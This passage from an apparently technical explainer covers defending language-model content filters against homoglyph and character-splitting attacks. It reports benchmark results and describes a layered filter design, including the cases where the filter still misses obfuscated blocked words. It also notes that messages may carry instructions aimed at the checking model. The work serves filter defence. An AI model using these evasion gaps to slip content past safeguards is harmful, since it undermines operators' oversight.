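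A language model can also take images of text as input, without a separate OCR step. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, drew each word as an image of 50 × 20 pixels. To save time, they drew the tokeniser's 32,001 tokens once and stored the images, so they later had to draw only unfamiliar words. When they replaced 10% of the characters in English text, their model's perplexity rose from 139 to 185, while that of a similar token-based model rose from 269 to 18,581. These figures may exaggerate the difference in how well the models understood the text, because perplexity also rises when a model fails to predict the altered fragments themselves.

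In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) measured correct answers instead. They replaced letters with characters from the confusables table that looked similar in their fonts. With 10% of letters replaced, their image-based models kept 54% to 83% of their normal accuracy, compared with 26% to 56% for two token-based models. But with 20% replaced, the largest MIXAR model's accuracy on simple questions about short stories fell from 34.6% to 11.4%. *Pixel-KWS* (2026) reports a similar advantage in software that listens for a typed keyword in speech. With look-alikes in the keyword, the image-based version made fewer errors than a character-based one at every substitution rate.

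MIXAR did much worse with fonts that were not in its training data. An operator can choose the font in which the text is drawn, so the sender's font does not matter. But if the chosen font lacks a rare character, the software has to take the glyph from another font or draw an empty box. Hu and colleagues' test used characters from Unicode's table, so it does not show how well the model reads characters outside that table.

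Image-based reading takes more computation than a table lookup, so it makes most sense for words that a less intensive check has flagged. It will still miss an odd-looking letter that the protected model can decode from context.

### Judging meaning

The operator can also check a message without a table of characters by giving it to a language model. The operator instructs the model to work out what the message says, decide whether it belongs to a forbidden category, and return a label.

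Zychlinski and Kainan point out that the mismatch between a filter and the model it protects can arise because the two learned from different data. If the same model checks the input and answers it, both steps use the same tokeniser and training, so the checker can probably read whatever the answering model can. An upgrade also changes both at once. Using a smaller, cheaper model as the checker would bring back some of the mismatch.

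A filter that uses the same model as the one answering can still misjudge a message, because judging a message is a different task from answering it. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort Chinese messages into hostile, abusive, benign and unclear. Splitting some characters into their parts, or replacing the parts with similar symbols from other scripts, raised the models' miss rate for harmful messages by 6.1 percentage points and the share of other messages they called harmful by 4.7 points.

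The models reversed 24.3% of the decisions they had made correctly on the original text, but overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. In a smaller, more balanced part of the test, the models were right about 65% of the time on unaltered text. If that rate held across the whole test, they lost about 16 points and regained 11, which suggests that many cases were close calls. The human annotators often disagreed about the labels, so some of the errors may reflect unclear categories. Rewritten Chinese characters are probably also harder to read than an English word with one Cyrillic letter.

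Warning the models about altered characters helped only slightly. For symbols from other scripts, the warning raised the share of correct decisions the models kept from 76.2% to 77.6%. Giving them the message as an image raised that share to 80.7%, though only 10 of the 12 models accepted images. For characters split into parts, images lowered the share from 83.6% to 78.1%. Wang and colleagues advise against treating odd-looking text as a sign of harm, since dialect and creative typography can look odd too.

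An operator could have the model rewrite the message in ordinary spelling before applying the keyword rules, but this adds mistakes. When Ochilov and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, to correct their scanned text, it restored 52.4% of the letters from the wrong alphabet. It also introduced 1,132 new errors in 5,204 lines, many of them in codes such as "KMK 2.01.03-19". A model they trained for the task restored 91.3% and introduced 84 errors, partly because their software rejected any correction that changed more than three characters in a line. The same limit would make a general model safer but prevent it from repairing a heavily altered message.

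The main drawback is an additional model call for each message. The operator must either wait for the verdict before generating the answer, or generate the answer at the same time and hold it back until the verdict arrives. The message may also contain instructions aimed at the checker. And the model cannot enforce a company's block on a rival's name unless its instructions include that name, and including 10,000 blocked terms is expensive.

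### A layered filter

A filter can run the cheap checks on every message and use the language model only when they find something unusual. Suppose a service supports English and Russian, expects questions about physics, and has blocked the word "paypal". It keeps the original message unchanged and makes a copy for checking:

1. Apply NFKC to the copy, delete invisible characters and split the text into words.
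2. Flag characters outside the expected set, which here contains English, Russian and Greek letters, digits, punctuation and common symbols.
3. Flag words that mix scripts.
4. Fold the words that contain a Latin letter and compare them with the blocked word.
5. If a flagged word still contains a non-English letter, replace that letter with a wildcard and compare again, provided that four known letters remain.
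6. Refuse the message if step 4 found a match. If there was only a flag or a wildcard match, have the language model judge the original, and tell it which blocked word may be present. Otherwise, let the message through.

The table shows three messages going through these steps. The Russian sentence means "Where can I buy sugar?" In the third message, the first a of "paypal" is Cyrillic, and the second is a look-alike from another script and is missing from the folding table.

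| Step | "Why is p = ρgh?" | "Где купить сахар?" | "Is paypal down?", altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. NFKC | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2. Expected characters | passes | passes | second look-alike flagged |
| 3. Mixed scripts | "ρgh" flagged | passes | "paypal" flagged |
| 4. Folding | "pgh", no match | not folded | only the first a restored, no match |
| 5. Wildcard | too few letters | not needed | "payp?l" matches |
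| 6. Decision | model finds a physics question | passes without a model call | model confirms the blocked name |
| Result | original answered | original answered | refused |

The physics question takes a little longer, but the protected model receives the formula with its ρ unchanged. If both look-alikes in "paypal" had been in the table, step 4 would have caught the word without a model call. If the low-compute checks flag 2% of a million messages, the language model judges only about 20,000 of them. The example leaves out rarity scores and OCR because they would mostly flag the same words. An operator could still add OCR for flagged words that are too short for wildcards.

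The language model's judgement may be uncertain, so the operator also needs a threshold for refusing a message. If a miss costs M, a wrongful refusal costs F, and p is the probability that the message contains the blocked word, refusal has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 10%. paultendo's namespace-guard includes a tool that sets warning and blocking thresholds from weights like these and a set of labelled examples. The set that comes with it has 120 malicious names and 20 harmless ones, so a chatbot operator would need a much larger sample of its own ordinary messages.

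Because step 4 folds only some words, this filter still misses a blocked word written entirely in Cyrillic letters. Folding every word would not help if one of those letters were unlisted. Only the language model could catch that word, and the checks that take less compute would not have sent the message to it. The operator could have the model judge a random 1% of unflagged messages to estimate how often this happens, but if ten messages in a million were like this, the sample would contain only one for every ten million messages the service received.
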